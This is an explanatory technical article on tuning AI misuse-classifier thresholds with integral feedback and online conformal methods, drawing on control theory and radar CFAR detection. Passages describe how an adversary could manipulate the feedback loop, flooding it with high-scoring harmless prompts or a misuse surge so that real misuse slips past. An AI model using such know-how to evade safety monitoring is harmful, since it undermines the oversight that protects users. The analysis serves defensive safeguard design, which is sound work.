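# Integral feedback for holding a misuse classifier's false-positive rate on target, and the labels it needs

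## Safety classifiers, thresholds and feedback: the terms needed

A misuse classifier is a model that reads an exchange between a user and an AI model and scores how likely it is to be prohibited, harmful use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI developers run these classifiers on live traffic and act on any exchange whose score passes a threshold. They typically choose the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of harmless exchanges, but that share changes as the traffic changes. Integral feedback could in principle move the threshold to compensate. It is a method from control engineering that keeps correcting a setting until the measured result matches a target. No developer seems to have published an account of a misuse classifier that works this way, so the case for it rests on control theory, statistics and what developers have disclosed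 about their classifiers.

### One exchange

In June 2026, a writer asked Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request, along with the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads. Fable answers if they flag nothing, but a less capable model, currently Opus 5, may answer a flagged biology request. No model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

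Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision out for a classifier that Google DeepMind developed. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations the main model computes anyway. The probe turns those activations into a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if

score > τ

where τ is the threshold. Raising τ flags less, and lowering it flags more.

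Real systems can have more than one threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that has two. A probe that needs little compute scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. Exchanges that score above the first threshold go to a larger classifier, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores exceeds the second threshold. Crossing the first threshold only uses more compute, so that threshold can be set low. The second directly affects users and is the natural one for a feedback loop to adjust.

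In the earlier Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how a developer picks such a number. They tried many combinations of thresholds for a pair of classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) while wrong refusals stayed under fixed limits. One limit was 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

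### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens a million exchanges, 100 of which are misuse. The counts below are hypothetical, and the number of benign exchanges flagged is rounded to 500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All exchanges | 580 | 999,420 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates come out of this table:

- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags: 580 in a million, or 0.058%.
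- The false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that it flags: 500 of 999,900, or 0.05%.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of misuse exchanges that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are misuse: 80 of 580, or about 14%.
- Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that are misuse: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

This classifier's precision is low. It flags only one benign exchange in 2,000, but benign exchanges outnumber misuse ten thousand to one, so about six of every seven flags are mistakes.

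A developer can read the bottom row from its logs. Filling in the two rows above it requires labels, which are judgements by a person or another model of whether each exchange was misuse. The flag rate is therefore the only one of the five that needs no labels. Prevalence is especially hard to obtain. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tests a guard model on public datasets, uses a standard threshold of 0.5 throughout and notes that the ratio of misuse to benign traffic needed for tuning is often unknown in real use.

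### Three kinds of drift

A threshold chosen on old data works only while new data look like the old data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calls this the stationarity assumption. The general term for its failure is drift, which has at least three sources that affect the table differently.

Benign traffic can change as people bring new tasks or write longer prompts, and harmless exchanges then score higher or lower than they used to. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) gives a small example, using a classifier that looks for copied text in emails between AI agents. Xiao set the threshold so that none of 192 legitimate replies raised an alert, then ran the classifier on 192 more that covered the same four kinds of task but came from differently worded requests and differently formatted records. With one model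 writing the emails, 15 of the new replies raised false alerts; with another model, 69 did. The rate can also be lower than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

Misuse can become more or less common. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulates an increase with a stream of ordinary traffic plus one campaign, a family of related misuse requests, whose rate climbs steadily to a cap of 0.30. In the table's example, a smaller increase, from 100 misuse exchanges in a million to 1,000, would raise the number of flags from 580 to about 1,300 if the classifier still caught 80% of the misuse. The false-positive rate would stay at 0.05% because the benign exchanges would not have changed.

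A policy change can also move an exchange from one row of the table to the other. If the developer decided to permit half of what the 100 misuse exchanges asked for, some 40 correct flags would become false positives, with no change in the traffic or in any score. Something similar happened with Meta's Llama Guard classifiers when successive releases changed the list of hazards they cover. The case of Anthropic's biology classifier involves both a policy change and a better classifier. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from safeguarded biology and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Part of that reduction comes from the change in what the classifier is supposed to catch. But Anthropic had said from the start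 that many of the earlier blocks were false positives, so part of it comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

Scores alone do not separate these causes well. Leong fed detectors a stream that switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, and notes that an alarm there reflects both the changed mix of harmful and benign prompts and the changed wording.

### What drift does to a fixed threshold

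A simple model illustrates how little the scores need to drift to move the false-positive rate off target. Suppose the raw scores of benign exchanges, before they are mapped to the range from 0 to 1, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.29 then flags 0.05% of benign exchanges, or 500 in a million.

If the benign mean drifts up by half a standard deviation, to 0.5, and nothing else changes, the threshold is only 2.79 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.26% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so false positives rise from 500 per million benign exchanges to about 2,600. If recall has not changed, precision in the table's example drops from 14% to about 3%. The threshold would have to rise to 3.79 to bring the false-positive rate back to 0.05%.

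Drift in the other direction is harder to notice because it lowers the false-positive rate, which looks like an improvement. With a mean of −0.5, the rate falls below 0.01%. The threshold is then higher than the developer's target requires, and the classifier lets through misuse that it could have caught within the false-positive budget.

Drift changes the false-positive rate by the largest factor at strict thresholds, because they sit far out in the tail, where the curve drops steeply. The same half-step of drift multiplies a 0.05% false-positive rate by about 5 and a 5% rate by only 2.5. Misuse classifiers tend to have strict thresholds, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) observes that guards in production run at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking too much benign traffic.

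The best evidence that this happens with actual models comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds. Then they replaced the underlying model with an updated release and ran the probes on the same prompts. The update changed the activations that the probes take as input, which changed the scores. This affects a fixed threshold in the same way as drift in the prompts.

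In a first set of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a second set of nine, between later versions of models or successive stages of their training, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Recall in that one also dropped, from about 74% to 37%, so the guard had become much more permissive. One update also showed the strictness effect, multiplying the false-positive rate by 6.8 at a 1% target and by 3.0 at a 5% target.

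AUROC, a common health check that measures the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, did not detect any of this. It depends only on how the prompts rank, so an update that adds the same amount to every score can push benign prompts over the threshold without changing AUROC. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

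The normal-distribution example simplifies real scores, though perhaps not by much. In about 90% of 63 test cases, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, using only the change in the benign scores' mean and standard deviation. Among the 22 cases where the rate had really moved, the figure was 77%. They tested their own probes on public models, so the results are little evidence of how often a deployed classifier drifts this far.

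### Feedback, by way of a thermostat

A heated room has the same problem as the threshold. Any fixed heater setting is right for one kind of weather.

A room that loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air needs 2,000 watts of heat to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. Control engineers call the 20 °C target the set point. The thermometer is the sensor. The error signal is the thermometer's reading minus the target, so a room at 17 °C has an error of −3 °C. (Many textbooks subtract the other way round.) The heater is the actuator, the part that changes the room's temperature. Feedback means that the error controls the heater, whose heat then changes the error.

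The simplest design is proportional control, in which the heater's power depends on the present error. Suppose the heater gives 400 watts for each degree the room is below its 20 °C target. The room then settles at 16 °C, where the four-degree error produces 1,600 watts, the same amount of heat the room loses at that temperature. It cannot settle at 20 °C, because there the error is zero and the heater is off. A higher gain, meaning more correction for a given error, narrows the gap without closing it. At 900 watts per degree, the room settles at 18 °C. *Feedback Systems*, a control engineering textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gives the general formula. The remaining error is the target divided by 1 + kP, where k is the gain and P is how far one unit of input eventually moves the process. In the book's example, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and at a gain of 8 the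 system becomes unstable.

Integral control instead uses the running sum of past errors. While the room is below 20 °C, the sum grows, and the heater's power grows with it. When the error reaches zero and stays there, the sum holds its value, which here corresponds to 2,000 watts. If the night turns colder and the room needs 2,500 watts, the temperature dips, the sum grows again, and the room returns to 20 °C without anyone having to calculate how much heat the walls lose.

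Åström and Murray prove this in general. Suppose the heater's power and the error both settle at constant values. If the constant error were not zero, its running sum would keep growing and so would the power, which contradicts the assumption that the power had settled, so the error must be zero. The proof holds even if the process is nonlinear or changes over time, but it assumes that a steady state exists, and a badly chosen gain can prevent one. In *Integral action*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Boyd tries several integral gains on a heated plate. A gain that is too low removes the error slowly, and one that is too high makes the temperature swing back and forth.

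The third option, a derivative term, responds to how fast the error is changing. It can ease the heater off when the room is warming quickly, before the temperature overshoots. It does nothing about a constant offset, which has no rate of change. It also amplifies sensor noise, which is one reason engineers often leave it out. In a survey of more than 100 power-plant units in China, cited by Åström and Murray, 94% of controllers combined proportional and integral terms and only 4% used all three. Noise would be a serious problem for a false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.05%, a batch of 10,000 benign exchanges contains five false positives on average, but could easily contain three or seven by chance.

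For a misuse classifier, the target would be a false-positive rate such as 0.05% and the actuator would be the threshold. A measured rate above the target gives a positive error, which raises the threshold. In the example above, an integral loop would have to raise the threshold from 3.29 to 3.79, which it could do without an estimate of the new mean.

Moving the threshold trades false positives against recall, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling misuse from legitimate use. Anthropic got its 85% reduction in biology by retraining. The scores also need to be spread out enough for a small change in the threshold to have an effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict. Because 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one, there is almost no room to tune a threshold.

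The sensor is the harder part. A thermometer measures room temperature continuously with almost no effort, but measuring a false-positive rate requires labels, and Leong notes that a degraded classifier produces no error signal until labels arrive. Integral controllers behave badly when left running without a sensor, which Boyd lists among the method's disadvantages. If the loop counted missing labels as zero false positives, it would register an error of −0.05% at every step and keep lowering the threshold, flagging more and more traffic. We therefore need to settle whether an integral loop can hold a false-positive rate on target while the traffic drifts, and where its error signal would come from.

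## How integral feedback holds an error rate, and what its guarantee says

An integral loop would do best if someone labeled every exchange correctly as soon as it ended. No developer has such labels, but statisticians have proved the most about this case. Their field, online conformal prediction, puts intervals around forecasts. A model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and the method adds an interval that should contain the true value, say, 90% of the time. When conditions drift, an interval of fixed width misses the true value too often or too rarely, much as a fixed threshold flags too many or too few benign exchanges.

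### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a correction by feedback: a miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, give a simpler version called quantile tracking. Let s(t) be the distance between the t-th forecast and the true value, and q(t) the distance the interval extends on either side of the forecast. The interval misses if s(t) > q(t), in which case err(t) = 1. Otherwise err(t) = 0. With a target miss rate α and a gain η, the rule is

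q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

The rule applies directly to a misuse classifier, which already flags an exchange when s(t) > q(t). Here s(t) is the score of the t-th benign exchange, q(t) is the threshold at that point, and α is the target false-positive rate, for example 0.0005 (0.05%). The error err(t) is 1 when the classifier flags a benign exchange. A wide interval corresponds to a high threshold, and an infinitely wide interval corresponds to a classifier that flags nothing.

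The loop skips exchanges labelled as misuse because the false-positive rate covers only benign ones, so t counts exchanges labelled benign rather than all traffic. Without labels, the loop could only update on every exchange, and it would then hold the flag rate on target instead of the false-positive rate.

With a 0.05% target, each false positive raises the threshold by 0.9995η and each unflagged benign exchange lowers it by 0.0005η. It therefore takes 1,999 unflagged benign exchanges to reverse the increase from one false positive. The increases and decreases balance only when the classifier flags one benign exchange in 2,000, which is the target.

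### Why the average comes right

Applying the rule T times gives

q(T+1) = q(1) + η × Σ(err(t) − α)

where the sum runs over the first T labelled benign exchanges. The threshold is its starting value plus the gain times the running sum of past errors, which makes this integral feedback. Rearranged, the same equation is

average of err(t) − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT)

The average error equals the net distance the threshold has moved, divided by ηT. If the threshold can only move a limited distance, the average error must shrink as labels accumulate.

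The threshold's range is limited if the scores have a limited range. Suppose that every score lies between −b and b and that the threshold starts at 0. Once the threshold reaches b, no score exceeds it. The classifier flags nothing, and the next step is downward. The threshold can therefore overshoot b by at most one upward step, which is smaller than η. Below −b the classifier flags everything, so the next step is upward. The threshold never gets further than b + η from its start, and so

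|observed false-positive rate − α| ≤ (b + η) / (ηT)

For scores between 0 and 1, the same argument works from any starting threshold in that range, with 1 in place of b.

This proof uses no probability, so it holds for every possible sequence of scores, however the traffic drifts. The loop can run without a value for b. It also still works from a poor starting threshold, and developers may well begin with one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, warns that a threshold set on curated benign prompts may give a very different false-positive rate on real users' traffic.

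The guarantee is so general that it holds even when someone deliberately pushes the threshold up. Suppose the gain is 0.1 and someone sends five harmless prompts designed to score very high. The classifier flags them, and the loop raises the threshold by about 0.5, as much as in the earlier drift example. It then takes about 10,000 unflagged benign exchanges to bring the threshold back down. The false-positive rate still averages out to its target, but misuse is easier to get past the classifier while the threshold is high.

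### Proportional or integral

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call quantile tracking "P control", for proportional, although their proof treats it as an integrator. Both names are defensible, depending on what counts as the controller's output. The threshold depends on the sum of all past errors, so control is integral if the threshold is the output. It is proportional if the output is the change in the threshold, q(t+1) − q(t), which depends only on the latest error. Similarly, when someone repeatedly turns a heater's dial in proportion to the current temperature error, each turn depends only on that error, but the dial's position depends on all the errors so far.

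The paper reserves "integral" for an additional term. If x(t) is the running sum of errors, this term is

K tan(x(t) log t / (C t))

where K and C are positive constants. While the sum is small, the tangent is nearly a straight line and the correction is mild. As the sum approaches a limit, the tangent grows without bound. For a classifier, too many false positives would push the threshold above any possible score until enough benign exchanges had gone unflagged. Engineers call such a function saturating. It removes the need for scores with a limited range, since the correction eventually exceeds even the highest score. The protection tightens slowly, though. The average error at which the term becomes infinite shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand labels to a million only halves it.

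The third component is a forecasting model, or "scorecaster", that predicts where the threshold should be next. The paper presents it as the counterpart of derivative control because it looks ahead, although it is usually a trained model rather than a simple rate of change. For a misuse classifier, it might learn that benign scores rise every weekday morning and raise the threshold in advance. Feedback then corrects the forecast's errors, and the long-run guarantee holds even if the forecast is poor.

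### Tests on real drift

Gibbs and Candès's original version, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts a percentile instead of the interval's width. It keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the target, and sets each interval's width so that this fraction of recent forecasts would have missed. A miss lowers the working rate and a hit raises it. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, with a 10% target and a gain of 0.005. A standard financial model, refitted daily to the previous 1,250 trading days, predicted each day's volatility, measured as the square of the day's return.

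Without feedback, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) strayed far from 90% over windows of 500 trading days. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, it broke down during the 2008 financial crisis. With feedback, coverage stayed within the range expected if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing the true value. The authors chose the paper's four featured stocks because the method without feedback clearly failed on them, but feedback worked well on all 12 stocks they examined.

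When Gibbs and Candès scored forecasts by absolute error instead of error relative to the predicted volatility, coverage fluctuated much more at the same gain. The absolute errors rose and fell with the market, so the loop had more drift to track. For a classifier, this suggests that keeping benign scores stable would help at least as much as tuning the loop.

Their other test replayed the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped when the count reached a new time zone, while the feedback version's stayed close to 90%.

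Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani ran their full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. The forecasts came from the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications, and the target was 80% coverage. In one ten-week stretch of the first winter, the original intervals missed eight times (20% coverage), while the corrected intervals missed three times (70%).

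Over the whole two years, however, the original intervals covered 82% of outcomes, slightly better than the target, even though they were nearly useless for part of that time. The corrected intervals covered 86% and were on average 37% wider. Much of the improvement came from the scorecaster, which learned from forecasting mistakes in other states, so the result is weaker evidence for integral feedback alone.

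In tests on electricity demand in New South Wales, two methods reached nearly the same average coverage with very different intervals. With a 90% target and a neural network as the forecaster, adaptive conformal inference covered 89.9% of outcomes and the full PID method covered 90.1%. But at least one in ten of the intervals from adaptive conformal inference was infinitely wide, and a classifier that behaved this way would regularly stop flagging anything. Its median interval spanned 43% of the range of demand, against 17.5% for the PID method, whose scorecaster could anticipate the daily cycle.

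The additions helped less reliably on share prices. For Google's shares, the researchers deliberately set a very low gain and then added the saturating integrator. This steadied coverage for most of the period from 2006 to 2014, but coverage began to oscillate towards the end. They attribute the oscillation at least partly to the integrator's long memory. After years of data, the overall average can be close to target while recent coverage is well off. Summing errors over only a recent window would address that. In some of the Amazon tests, a generic scorecaster made coverage and interval widths more erratic, because there was little to predict and it added noise.

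All of these tests had target miss rates of 10% or 20%. A well-adjusted loop gets a miss about every ten steps at 10%, but only about every 2,000 benign exchanges at a 0.05% false-positive rate. The experiments are good evidence that feedback can follow real drift, but they provide little evidence of how well it does so when errors are 200 times rarer.

### Choosing the gain

In the earlier drift example, the threshold had to rise from 3.29 to 3.79. A rough calculation shows how two gains would compare:

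| | Gain of 0.1 | Gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign exchanges needed to cover 90% of the distance, on average | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Range of the false-positive rate about two-thirds of the time, once settled | 0.03% to 0.08% | 0.04% to 0.06% |

The higher gain responds ten times faster, but each chance false positive also moves the threshold ten times further. In a simplified model of drift, Gibbs and Candès show that the gain that best balances these effects is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal setting typically changes from one step to the next. Faster drift therefore requires a higher gain, but a developer does not know in advance how fast the traffic will drift.

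One response is to run several copies of the loop with different gains. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight, with gains from 0.001 to 0.128, and give more weight to those that have done well recently. In a simulation where the drift went from small to large and back, this method adjusted its effective gain quickly. An earlier method that weighted all past performance equally was slow to raise its gain and never lowered it again. The new method held coverage near 90% for four stocks and for COVID-19 case counts in four large US counties. On stable data it did slightly worse than its rivals because it can never reduce the gain to zero.

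Another option is to let the gain shrink over time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that on stable data, the threshold converges to the correct value if the gain shrinks suitably. With a constant gain, under mild conditions, the threshold swings infinitely often between covering everything and covering nothing, although such swings may be rare if the gain is small.

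Their experiments, on electricity demand and on 45,000 shuffled images, compared a constant gain of 0.05 with one that shrank in proportion to t^(−0.6). Coverage over windows of 1,000 steps was steadier with the constant gain. It was even steadier than with the best fixed threshold, because the constant-gain loop overcorrected. After a chance run of misses, it made the interval so wide that the next hit was certain. A developer who sees an unusually steady false-positive rate should therefore check whether the threshold is fluctuating widely.

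A shrinking gain suits stable traffic better than drifting traffic. After a million labels, a gain of t^(−0.6) has fallen to about 0.00025, too low to respond quickly when the traffic changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore suggest raising it again whenever the data appear to have shifted, which requires some way to detect the shift.

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes a method that needs no gain because it treats the problem as a series of bets. At a low target, errors are rare and call for much larger corrections than successes do. The method accounts for this asymmetry, which is extreme for misuse classifiers. On American Express share prices, with a 95% target, it covered 93.2% of outcomes and never missed more than four days in a row. An older betting method that treats errors and successes symmetrically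 once missed 15 days in a row. The method of eight parallel gains covered 95.6%, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. Most of these tests had miss-rate targets between 5% and 25%, so the advantage at 0.05% is still theoretical.

Loops that hold the same error rate can differ in other measures of performance. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 PID controllers on the same simulated data and found coverage between 90.1% and 90.9% for all of them, but noticeably different interval widths. A weighted combination of the controllers gave intervals 4.8% to 6.6% narrower than a standard PID setting on bicycle-hire data from Washington, DC, and 1.7% to 3.3% narrower on electricity data from Ordos in China. However, in simulations with abrupt shifts, the combination's coverage dipped somewhat further than the standard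 setting's, and the proof that long-run misses stay within the target needs an extra stability condition. For a classifier, the corresponding gain would be a lower threshold on average, and so better recall, at the same false-positive rate.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, largely keep the feedback rule but change the data it uses. When each new outcome arrives, they recompute the errors of past forecasts under the updated model, so that old errors do not distort the next interval. This cut interval widths by up to about 30%. Their method for reducing the computation this requires works only for certain regression models. A developer who replaces a classifier's underlying model could do something similar by rescoring stored benign exchanges.

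### What a long-run average leaves open

The guarantee is weak at the low error rates that misuse classifiers need. If adaptive conformal inference starts at its target α, with α below one half and gain γ, its average error rate after T labelled benign exchanges is within (1 − α + γ)/(γT) of the target. With a 0.05% target and Gibbs and Candès's gain of 0.005, this bound is about 201/T. Guaranteeing an average within 0.01 percentage points of the target therefore takes about two million labelled benign exchanges. After 100,000, the bound still allows a deviation of 0.2 percentage points, four times the target.

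This bound is for the worst case. Gibbs and Candès regard it as roughly tight just after a bad start. They prove better results for a loop that has settled and is under slow drift, but only the worst-case bound holds for any traffic.

A higher gain reduces the number of labels the bound requires but can make the loop useless. A gain of 0.005 is already too high for a 0.05% target. The first false positive would lower the working rate from 0.05% to about −0.45%, and the classifier flags nothing while the rate is below zero. Each unflagged benign exchange raises the rate by only 0.00025 percentage points, so it would take about 1,800 of them before the classifier could flag anything again. Any misuse in that time would get through. If the recent scores give accurate percentiles, the classifier would be switched off about 60% of the time in the long run, even though its average false-positive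 rate would be exactly on target. A gain of 0.00005 would largely prevent this, but the bound would require 200 million labels.

A method can even meet the target without looking at the scores. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses the widest possible interval most of the time and the narrowest for the rest. The equivalent for a misuse classifier is to flag everything 0.05% of the time and nothing otherwise, which makes both its false-positive rate and its recall 0.05%.

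Bhatnagar and colleagues rule out such methods with a second test, based on the quantile loss. For a 0.05% target, this loss adds 0.9995 for each unit by which a benign score exceeds the threshold, and 0.0005 for each unit by which the threshold exceeds the score. The fixed threshold with the lowest total loss is the one that 0.05% of benign scores exceed. On simple data, the gap between the all-or-nothing method's total loss and that of the best fixed threshold grows in proportion to the number of exchanges. There is more reason to expect quantile tracking to pass, because each of its updates is a step of gradient descent on this loss, which means it moves the threshold in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss.

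Adaptive conformal inference could meet its target error rate on average without finding the right setting, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues raised this objection in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) and proposed a stricter standard, under which the rate must be right at each value of the threshold separately. A loop that alternates between flagging everything and flagging nothing fails this standard. Gibbs and Candès answered the objection in their 2023 paper by grouping their stock-market results according to the working miss rate in force at the time. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in a large majority of the groups, so their method was doing more than cancelling errors. The calculation above shows that this reassurance does not extend to a 0.05% target with the same gain.

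Averaging the false-positive rate across users can hide as much as averaging it over time. Suppose 2% of benign exchanges come from biologists, and the classifier flags 2% of those but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.05%, so the loop has no error to correct, even though biologists are wrongly flagged 200 times as often as other users.

Bastani and colleagues' standard also requires the right rate within each group. A simple way to aim for this is to keep a separate running sum of errors for each group, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani suggest. But each sum then needs its own labels. If the biologists' loop needed two million labelled benign exchanges, the developer would have to label every exchange from biologists among 100 million exchanges. Strict guarantees can also slow the response to change. Gibbs and Candès ran a group-free version of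 Bastani and colleagues' method on drifting data, and it often performed almost the same as no feedback.

### The cost in recall

Even a perfect loop controls only one of the two error rates. To see what happens to the other, add misuse to the drift example. Suppose misuse scores are normally distributed around 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and stay there while the benign mean rises from 0 to 0.5. In a million exchanges, 100 of them misuse, the results are approximately:

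| | Threshold | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 3.29 | 500 | 76% | 13% |
| After the drift, threshold unchanged | 3.29 | 2,600 | 76% | 3% |
| After the drift, threshold corrected | 3.79 | 500 | 58% | 10% |

In the last row, the loop has brought the false-positive rate back to its target, but the classifier now misses 18 more of the 100 misuse exchanges. The drift moved the two groups of scores closer together, from 4 standard deviations apart to 3.5, and changing the threshold can't move them apart again.

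If the misuse scores had also risen by 0.5, the corrected threshold would also have restored recall to 76%. The loop would have made the same correction in both cases, because it updates only on benign exchanges.

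## Flag rate and false-positive rate are different targets

Without labels, quantile tracking can hold only the flag rate on target. This can be nearly the same as holding the false-positive rate on target, or very different.

### How the two rates are related

Every flag lands either on a benign exchange or on misuse, so

flag rate = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × recall

In the earlier table of a million exchanges, the flag rate of 0.058% is the sum of about 0.050% from benign exchanges (0.9999 × 0.05%) and 0.008% from misuse (0.01% × 80%).

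Rearranging the equation gives the gap between the two rates:

flag rate − false-positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

Any useful classifier flags a larger share of misuse than of benign traffic, so its flag rate is higher than its false-positive rate. The difference is at most the prevalence of misuse. If 0.1% of exchanges are misuse, the two rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

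Whether 0.1 points matters depends on the target. It is at most a tenth of a 1% target, but twice a 0.05% target. Holding the flag rate therefore roughly holds the false-positive rate only if misuse is rare compared with the target, not just compared with all traffic.

Suppose that benign scores are normally distributed around 0 and misuse scores around 3.2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that 0.1% of exchanges are misuse. A loop that holds the flag rate at 0.05% settles at a threshold of about 3.60. The false-positive rate is then 0.016%, about a third of the 0.05% the developer may have intended, and recall is 34%. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, recall would be 46%.

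### A loop without labels

The update rule barely changes:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(flag(t) − target)

Here t counts all exchanges, and flag(t) is 1 if the classifier flags the t-th exchange and 0 otherwise. The proof in the last section doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the long-run guarantee also holds for the flag rate. Flags can also be measured without error, because they are the system's own output.

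The loop can also run much faster when it targets the flag rate. The worst-case guarantee then requires two million exchanges of any kind instead of two million labelled benign ones, and a popular service might handle that many in a day or two.

When only benign traffic drifts, a flag-rate loop works nearly as well as one with perfect labels. In the earlier drift example, the labelled loop moved the threshold to 3.79. A loop that held the original flag rate would have moved it to 3.78 and left the false-positive rate at 0.052% instead of 0.05%. A developer could reasonably accept that error to avoid labelling millions of exchanges.

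### A surge of misuse

Problems arise when the prevalence of misuse changes. The figures below are for a hypothetical classifier with the same score distributions and a 1% flag target, where misuse rises from 0.1% to 2% of exchanges while benign traffic stays the same. Counts are rounded.

| | Before the surge | During the surge, threshold fixed | During the surge, flag-rate loop |
|---|---|---|---|
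| Prevalence | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Threshold | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.27 |
| Flag rate | 1% | 2.5% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 47% |
| Precision | 8% | 64% | 95% |
| Misuse missed, per million exchanges | 200 | 4,000 | 10,500 |

The extra misuse pushes the flag rate above 1%, so the loop raises the threshold until the rate returns to 1%. A flag-rate dashboard still shows 1%, and reviewers find that nearly every flag is correct. But the classifier now misses more than half of the misuse, and it misses over 50 times as many misuse exchanges as before. A loop on the false-positive rate, with correct labels, would not have changed the threshold, because the benign exchanges did not change.

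A better classifier would hardly help, because recall can't exceed the flag target divided by the prevalence. If a system may flag only 1% of exchanges and 2% are misuse, it can catch at most half of the misuse, and the 47% recall in this example is already close to that limit.

The loop's speed, which helps against benign drift, makes this worse. With a gain of 0.01, the threshold covers 90% of the distance to 3.27 within about 20,000 exchanges, or half an hour for a service that handles a million exchanges a day. After the surge ends, the threshold takes about another 14,000 exchanges to come most of the way back, and recall stays below normal in the meantime. An adversary who could send enough traffic might cause such a surge on purpose.

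### How radar avoids counting targets

Radar engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. A radar has to distinguish echoes from ships or aircraft from noise and clutter, such as reflections from the sea. The strength of this background varies from place to place, so a fixed threshold would give too many false alarms over rough water and miss targets over calm water.

The standard answer is constant false alarm rate detection, or CFAR. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, describes how it works. The radar divides its range into cells and tests each one against its surroundings. It ignores the nearest cells, called guard cells, because a large target can spill into them. It then reports a target if

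power in the tested cell > τ × total power in N nearby cells

If the power of the clutter follows an exponential distribution, the false-alarm probability is (1 + τ)^(−N), however strong the clutter is. Weinberg's examples use N = 32 nearby cells and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The formula gives a τ of about 0.33, which puts the threshold at 10.7 times the average power of the nearby cells. If the clutter's average power were known exactly, the threshold could be 9.2 times that power. Having to estimate it raises the threshold, which slightly reduces detection.

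CFAR aims at the false-alarm rate directly because it estimates only the background and doesn't count the targets the radar has reported. It needs no labels because it assumes that the nearby cells contain no targets.

That assumption fails if, for example, one of the 32 nearby cells contains an echo 100 times as strong as the clutter. The total power and the threshold then roughly quadruple, and a real target in the tested cell can go unreported. Weinberg's simulations show that a strong interfering target can seriously degrade detection. The surge example has the same flaw because misuse contaminates the traffic that the loop uses to set its threshold.

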